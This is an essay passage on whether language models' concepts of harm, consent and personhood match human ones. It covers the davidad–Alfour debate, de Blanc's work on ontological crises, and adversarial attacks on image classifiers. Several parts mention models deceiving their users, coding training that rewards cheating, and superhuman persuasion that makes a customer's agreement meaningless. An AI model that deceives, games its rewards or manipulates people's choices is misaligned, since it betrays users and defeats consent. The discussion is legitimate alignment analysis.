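A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether it would react as they did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority, or the lack of one, in 13 of the 20 cases. OpenHermes, an older model, matched it in only 7, but its reactions to explicit benefits and vivid suffering were closer to people's. With so few cases, this comparison between two models is shaky. Still, a model can agree with people on familiar cases for reasons that lead it to different verdicts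 when the cases change.

### The gap on consent and personhood

The studies described so far cover harm fairly well, but none tests how a model represents consent or personhood, which they cover only indirectly.

Liberty is the closest concept to consent in moral foundations theory. In one scenario from Kirgis's survey, a man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party, which puts pressure on a choice that belongs to her. In the smallest model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, the direction for liberty was closer to those for loyalty and authority (0.32 each) than to the one for care (0.22), perhaps because people mostly write about oppression when they write about groups and their leaders. This result is some evidence about how the model represents domination, but very little about whether it could distinguish willing from unwilling agreement.

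Schwarz's pairs come closer in one respect. Whether it is harmful to break into a computer network depends on whether the owner has authorized it, just as the difference between the two men with identical scars depended on what each had asked for. Schwarz writes the relation as

H = h(T, I, C)

where H is whether a request is harmful, T is its text, I is the person's intention and C is the context, including who has authorized what. A detector sees only T. If the owner's permission isn't mentioned, or if the person making the request lies about it, the detector has nothing to go on, and neither does the model.

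A detector for consent could have the same problem as the harm detectors. If researchers trained it on consent forms and accounts of assaults, it would probably learn to recognize paperwork and violence rather than consent. Training it on pairs of signings that differ only in whether the signer is willing would help, but researchers would still have to compare the results with word counts. For personhood, they could separately vary whether a being can plan, whether it can suffer and whether anyone has duties to it, then test whether the model has one representation for all three or several.

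### Has a natural abstraction of good appeared?

In *Dialogue*, davidad, who directs an AI safety research program at the British funding agency ARIA, says that models changed suddenly somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He says earlier models mirrored human values, but he thinks later ones had grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good.

He now believes that, in practice, the most efficient way to build a brilliant strategist is to have a machine learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and make them more coherent. AlphaZero and similar systems had earlier persuaded him that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without any moral understanding, and he still thinks that is possible. In an interview with Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he says it is crucial that today's models read human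 literature before they begin to pursue goals. He thinks it would be almost impossible to get the same result through rewards alone.

But he doesn't equate goodness with human values. He expects minds that developed independently to agree on compassion and on avoiding coercion, but not on giving every person one vote, because it is hard to say in general what counts as one individual. If he is right, something like consent would be natural too, while the category of person would be more doubtful.

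Gabriel Alfour, whose projects include helping people coordinate to slow AI development, holds that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. He thinks human moral judgment works reasonably well close to ordinary experience but fails badly outside it. He says models give contradictory answers depending on how someone asks, and regularly deceive him. He also suspects that "morality" is a label for several things that don't naturally belong together. He thinks a model can more easily learn what people understand about goodness than what goodness is.

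Alfour's distinction exposes the weak point in davidad's case, which is that every model davidad cites learned from human text. If these models sound wise, they may have found an abstraction that any mind would find, or they may have summarized the wisest human writing very well. Their conversations would be the same either way. Even if the models improve on what people wrote, they could be extending human ideas rather than departing from them.

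The two also disagree about what the models' failures mean. davidad accepts that models still often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. He attributes much of the deception to training on coding tasks, which he thinks rewarded a cheating personality, and to instructions that treat the model as an adversary. He tells Vals that learning an abstraction, acting on it by default and acting on it under attack are different achievements. Alfour replies that a good imitation of moral understanding in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do with power, and that most people who have a human sense of morality would still be terrible rulers.

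davidad also cites emergent misalignment. If a little training in one kind of bad conduct makes a model bad in general, then models must be able to generalize moral concepts to unfamiliar situations, and a little training in good conduct might spread in the same way. Alfour gives this work almost no weight. The inference does have a gap, because a model could have one well-defined villain and many incompatible heroes.

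### What would settle it?

Alfour proposed that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to answer hard practical questions, and davidad tried to answer some. On abortion, davidad said a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that most babies would also die without someone to look after them, so he didn't see why survival outside the womb should make the difference. On choosing embryos for their genes, davidad thought it good to widen the range of human genes without coercion and wrong to narrow it. Alfour agreed that coercion matters, but thought whether a change widens or narrows the range depends almost entirely on how one measures the range.

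These are largely disputes about the boundaries of "person" and "consent". Two thoughtful people who both wanted to find a natural boundary settled on different ones.

davidad doesn't think disagreement counts for much. Physicists can't reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, he points out to Vals, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. The comparison is less helpful than it seems. Physicists who disagree about quantum gravity agree about the result of nearly every experiment they can carry out, while people disagree about abortion in ordinary hospitals.

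davidad also compared goodness with integrals in mathematics, a simple concept that takes many unrelated tricks to apply. He would expect aliens to have mostly the same tricks. Alfour answered that if morality were like that, there would be a standard definition, whole classes of solved problems and a set of tools that reliably solve them. davidad replied that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He thinks the rights to life and property, the rule of law and concern for animals may be early solutions of this kind. Alfour thinks these rights have so many qualifications that they show how little we understand them.

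They did say what evidence might count. Alfour would be impressed if people reliably solved coordination problems, worked out how to raise children well, or settled some long-running disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prison, in a way that became common knowledge. He added that the agreement must not come from models persuading everyone. He would also take seriously a study that put models in many realistic moral situations and classified what they did.

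davidad puts little trust in existing tests and none in tests made of questions and answers. He thinks that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. But he did make a prediction with a date, which is that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. *Dialogue* doesn't supply a way to score this, and agreement would be ambiguous in any case. People who had all asked the same few models for advice might agree with each other whether or not the advice was good.

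Kirgis's result shows how hard it is to find a decisive test, because the ratings are consistent with two explanations. davidad could say that capable models depart from human ratings because the models are correcting errors in those ratings, while someone who shares Alfour's doubts could say that the models reflect what their developers reward.

### Judging a model by talking to it

davidad says that his confidence in a natural abstraction of good returned over the past year as a result of talking to models about it. Alfour had expected this to happen, and regards it as a reason to discount the conclusion.

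His argument doesn't assume that the models intend to manipulate anyone. People adapt to whatever they spend time with. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden would develop a taste in them, and someone who talks to a model for long enough will begin to share its associations and imagine its reactions. Models also tend to answer in terms that suit the user, and people who get nothing intelligible from them stop using them, so those who continue are likely to find the models unusually insightful.

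davidad accepts much of this. He says he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgment, and he wants some people to avoid them entirely as a safeguard. He thinks the risk is worth taking because somebody has to understand what is happening inside these systems. His advice to heavy users is to insist on honesty and learn to catch increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour considers this advice harmful. A user who keeps objecting to lies until no more appear may have made the model honest, or may have reached the point where the lies are too good to notice.

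Long experience could still be valuable, since a person who has used a model for a thousand hours has seen it in situations that no short test includes. But those hours may also change how the person judges the model. One remedy would be to collect decisions by models and by people in real disputes, remove anything that reveals who made them, and give them to judges who rarely use language models and have not talked to the ones being tested. If davidad is right about the sudden change, these judges should prefer the newer models' decisions to the older models'.

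## Would the categories survive new theories and new kinds of beings?

Even if people and machines came to agree about every case of personhood, harm and consent so far, their agreement could later break down in several ways, and a category that survives one may not survive the others. Neuroscientists might find that the brain contains nothing like a single self, which would change the theory of persons but not the people themselves. Engineers might build minds that can copy themselves, which would give the theory a new kind of being to cover. Or someone might tell a machine to create as many persons as possible, and it would search for the arrangement of matter that fits its concept of a person using the fewest resources.

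### Temperature and phlogiston

People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. The new theory changed how physicists understood heat, but it didn't make the old readings wrong.

The concept of phlogiston did worse, because nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn by releasing this substance, and that a candle under a glass goes out when the air can absorb no more of it. But wood gets lighter when it burns and metals get heavier, so weighing gave contradictory answers about how much phlogiston had escaped. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain in weight by oxygen from the air. Still, the phlogiston chemists had correctly guessed that burning, rusting and breathing were related, and chemists still group them together, though with a different explanation.

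The natural latents theorem guarantees that any good enough theory of a gas will still contain its temperature. Nothing guaranteed the same for phlogiston.

An agent whose goals refer to one theory has a practical problem when it adopts another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

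De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state s in the new model into probabilities over the states o of the old one, and then apply the old goal:

U_new(s) = Σ P(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find the translation, a program looks for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, the result should roughly match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

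He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares about equally. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

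If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would assign full value to the new second square and about half to the middle one. The right-hand end translates cleanly because the agent can see when it is there, whereas the inner squares all look alike. Moral categories may also translate more cleanly when they depend on something observable, like a broken ankle, than on something hidden, like private willingness.

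De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. It also provides no way to mark an old category as a mistake. It gives every new state some translation, so an agent that wanted to conserve phlogiston would keep that goal even after adopting a theory in which phlogiston doesn't exist.

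### Which category is like which?

Bodily damage, like temperature, is a category that has survived new theories. Healers set broken legs long before anyone knew about cells, and the discovery of cells didn't change what counts as a broken leg. Some other supposed harms were abandoned, as phlogiston was. Courts once punished people for making their neighbors' cattle sick by witchcraft. Cattle still got sick after people had a better theory of disease, but witchcraft was no longer a crime that explained it. Setbacks to interests depend on a default that doesn't come from physics, so new physics can't remove it.

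The concept of an agent would probably survive too, since Dennett seems right that neuroscience won't replace talk of beliefs. The idea of a soul, or of a self that starts its own choices from nothing, seems more likely to be discarded, as phlogiston was. Giving up one of these ideas need not change the others. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* quotes the writer Wei Dai, who observes that someone who loses faith in God still sees a world of self, other people and inanimate matter. Coming to see the world as only microscopic particles would be a far bigger change.

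Consent is more vulnerable to new theories. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people tell free choices from manipulated ones by tracing causes back until they reach somebody's free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the causes seem to lead back through you to Bob. But choices have earlier causes in hormones, upbringing and circumstance, so the chain never stops where people intuitively expect it to. If he is right, "it was her own decision" is somewhat like an explanation that relies on phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist.

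One critic replied that most of the ordinary picture can be rescued. Engineers already say that a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error toward zero, and this doesn't require uncaused causes. Neither does the test of whether a refusal would have stopped the surgeon, so that test would survive too. It is still unclear which influences on the answer were acceptable.

### When features stop going together

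A compact summary works only because the features it covers occur together. Someone with the same body as yesterday's borrower also has the borrower's memories and plans, so a lender who knows it is the same person can answer three yes-or-no questions, about body, memories and plans. If yes and no are equally likely, the lender needs 1 bit for all three.

Now suppose some of the beings the lender meets are minds for which the three answers vary independently. The table shows how much information the lender needs on average.

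| Whom the lender meets | Bits for all three answers |
|---|---|
| Only ordinary people | 1.0 |
| Ordinary people nine times out of ten | 1.5 |
| Only minds whose features vary independently | 3.0 |

In the middle case, "same person" is still useful if the lender also keeps a list of exceptions. In the last case it no longer simplifies anything, and the lender would do better to track bodies, memories and plans separately. The best summary changes because the world has changed, not because the lender made a mistake or learned a better theory.

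Defenders of natural abstractions can accept this, because they expect only learners in similar surroundings to share concepts. But this restriction makes it harder to rely on today's categories when planning for the future. As Byrnes points out, to judge a new technology we have to picture the world after it has spread, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours.

**Person.** If a software mind called Ana borrows $1,000 and then copies itself, both copies remember taking the loan. The lender can collect $2,000 if each copy owes the full amount, and Ana can escape debt by copying itself if neither does. The copies could split the debt, but a vote is harder to split. If every copy gets one, Ana can win an election by making enough copies. If they share one, two minds with quite different opinions will still have half a vote each twenty years later. Merging causes the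 reverse problem, because if one copy commits a crime and then merges with an innocent mind, nobody can punish one without punishing the other. Personhood is partly a status that communities confer, so a legislature could settle these questions, but it would probably need separate rules for debts, votes and protection from deletion, which the single category "person" now mostly covers.

Deciding which of these minds matter could be just as difficult. *Notes on technical alignment* suggests that people extend sympathy partly through inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to relatives and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI with similar drives might be indifferent to human welfare, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources that could have helped people. Such detectors could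 also miss a software mind that has no face, or respond to a smiling robot that feels nothing.

**Harm.** Suppose someone pauses a software mind for a year without asking, then restarts it from the same state. Stopping an animal's heart and brain for a year would do about the worst damage possible. The software mind feels no pain, loses no memories and works as well as before. It may have missed the last year of a friend's life, which is a setback if the default is that it keeps running. But if somebody else was paying for its server, people could dispute that default, much as they dispute what the bystander with the pill owed the patient.

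Backups separate the features further. If a vandal deletes a mind and its owner restores it from yesterday's copy, the mind has lost one day. That could be a death followed by the creation of a replacement, or it could be more like a memory gap after heavy drinking. To predict how hard a mind will resist deletion, an observer would have to know about its backups and what it thinks of them. In animals, damage, pain, lost time and the risk of death usually occur together, which is largely why damage looked like a good candidate for a natural abstraction. The category of damage would probably survive a new theory but might not survive the arrival of new kinds of minds.

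**Consent.** Suppose there are 1,000 possible sales pitches, each with an independent 1% chance of working on a given customer. A salesperson who knows little about the customer picks one and has a 1% chance of success. A persuader who could predict the customer's reaction to every pitch would fail only if none worked, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost everyone would say yes to this persuader, so a yes would be almost no evidence of what the customer wanted beforehand.

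The customer was competent, heard no lies and could have walked away. When all three are true with a human persuader, the answer usually depends more on the customer than on the seller. With a superhuman persuader, all three can be true even when it doesn't. Byrnes argues more generally that the better an observer can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person is expressing their own agency, because the observer sees the choice as the predictable result of whatever it decides to say. He adds that people already tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

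He considers several ways to draw the line and finds none that works for the systems he studies. One is to compare what the customer wants now with what they would have wanted if the AI had said nothing, but telling someone a plain fact can also change what they want. Another is to ask what the customer would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, but there may be no definite answer. A third is to forbid the AI to aim at any particular decision. This fits ordinary intuition best, but a good teacher also aims at a result when she notices that a student is confused and tries another explanation until the student understands.

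A reader proposed asking people in advance which changes of mind they would accept. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, and they could refuse to talk to certain persuaders on the same grounds. Asking beforehand is important because someone an AI had brainwashed would be delighted with the result. This may be the most workable version of consent for such cases, but it moves consent from the purchase to the decision to have the conversation.

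### Searching for the exceptions

Even if the world and everyone's theories stayed the same, a category could fail when something searches for cases that satisfy it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) ran the experiment behind Kulveit's comparison of apples and toasters. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, they observe that image classifiers and people agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, including blurred and noisy ones. They think the two follow slightly different rules. Ordinary tests rarely include pictures on which the rules give different answers, but an attacker can search for them.

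In the standard attack, each color value of each pixel may change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is enough to make an ordinary classifier mislabel almost every picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave their classifier each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with a little noise and jitter. They suspected that it helps people to see objects at many distances and degrees of blur. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a classifier's last layer label a dog as a car, predictions from its earlier layers are still "dog". So they combined the predictions of many layers in a way that stopped any single one from dominating. They reported that the classifier still labeled about 72% of attacked pictures correctly with 10 categories and 48% with 100.

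A stronger attack undid much of that success. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used it on the released version of the classifier, and accuracy fell from 62% to 11% with 10 categories and from 48% to 14% with 100. The exceptions already existed, but the classifier's method of combining layers had kept the earlier attack from identifying which changes to try.

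Some of the changes that fooled the classifier still looked meaningful to people, such as ones that made a cat more like a dog. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) found something similar in ordinary models without retraining them. If a program adjusts an image at many resolutions at once to match a description, it produces a natural-looking picture instead of noise. So using several resolutions brings the machine's categories closer to ours in one respect, because a search restricted in this way tends to find things we would recognize, but the boundaries of those categories may still differ from ours.

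Later evidence points the same way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers that had been trained on pictures altered to fool them, which made them hard to fool with small changes. On pictures designed to be controversial, people largely agreed with each other, but individual classifiers mostly agreed with people no more often than chance. However, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often work out which label a machine will give to an image that fools it, so they can make some sense of the machine's mistakes even when they don't share them.

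A learner can misclassify some cases even when the category is simple and natural. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that learned to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. No category could be much more compact or have a cleaner gap at its boundary. The network was almost always right, but it still assigned some points on one sphere to the other.

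### Does the lesson carry over to harm and consent?

The arithmetic of searching applies here too. Suppose an AI's concept of harm matches ours on all but one of a million possible plans, and the exception is a terrible plan that it rates as the least harmful. If the AI picks a plan at random, the chance of disaster is one in a million, but if it searches all of them for the least harmful, disaster is certain. People do a milder version of this to each other. A website that tries out dozens of cookie notices until nearly every visitor clicks "accept" is optimizing for consent as the law defines it, and probably gets less and less of what the law was meant to protect.

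A real planner won't necessarily run into such disagreements. An attacker searches specifically for pictures that people and machines label differently, while an AI trying to reduce harm isn't looking for them. Whether it finds one anyway depends on how far it searches and how strange its options are. A hospital assistant choosing between two drugs will probably never encounter a case where its concept of harm differs from ours.

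The moral counterpart of several resolutions might be to require that an act look harmless to several independent observers, such as the patient that evening, a doctor with a scan, and the family ten years later. Damage leaves many traces, and it would be hard to fake them all. Consent leaves fewer, and a skilled persuader could affect most of them at once. Moral errors can also be harder to catch, because while a person can see that the attacked picture still shows an apple, a machine's search for agreement might include changing people's minds, and then the people who would have noticed the error may no longer think it is one.

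### Checking a concept against a feeling

People adjust their moral concepts in a way that Byrnes thinks an AI may not. When someone asks whether a strange new way of life would count as human flourishing, we imagine it from various angles and notice how we feel about it. "Flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good", so if we dislike what we imagine, we say it isn't flourishing. The concept seems to apply reliably to new cases because we keep adjusting it to fit our reactions.

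An AI might have learned the same word as a bundle of associations. In Byrnes's example, an AI that tries to be helpful meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could argue out of his faith. Some of its associations with "helpful" favor doing so and others don't. A person would think it over and arrive at a feeling about it. An AI without human-like social instincts would have nothing comparable to guide it, and Byrnes finds it hard to predict what it would do.

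In *Notes on technical alignment*, he describes a dilemma that comes from giving the AI human reactions to learn from. If the AI keeps learning from new judgments of good and bad, new technology will eventually produce cases where the judgments reward the wrong thing. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He leans toward letting it keep learning, partly because people already live this way.

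Several readers thought Byrnes was underrating current models. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons in detail about unusual situations using moral intuitions it got from human writing and later training. Another guessed that if Byrnes thought about a possible future for a day, his verdict would be closer to Claude Opus's than to most people's. A third argument was that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. For most of history people saw slavery every day and few objected, so inborn compassion alone evidently did not correct their concept of a person.

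Byrnes answers that strange cases are often less new to a language model than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A story about uploaded minds is less new to a model than the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. That seems right, and it makes good answers about Ana and her copies weaker evidence that the categories would survive new cases. But people's judgments also depend on what is familiar to them, as one of the readers noted, since the Egyptian would probably disapprove of much that we are sure about.

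An AI could also make up for the missing check by asking people how they feel about a new case before acting on it. This should work well for a new drug or an unfamiliar kind of contract. It would work less well for software minds if our sympathy depends on faces and voices. It would also work less well if a persuasive AI had already influenced the people it was asking.
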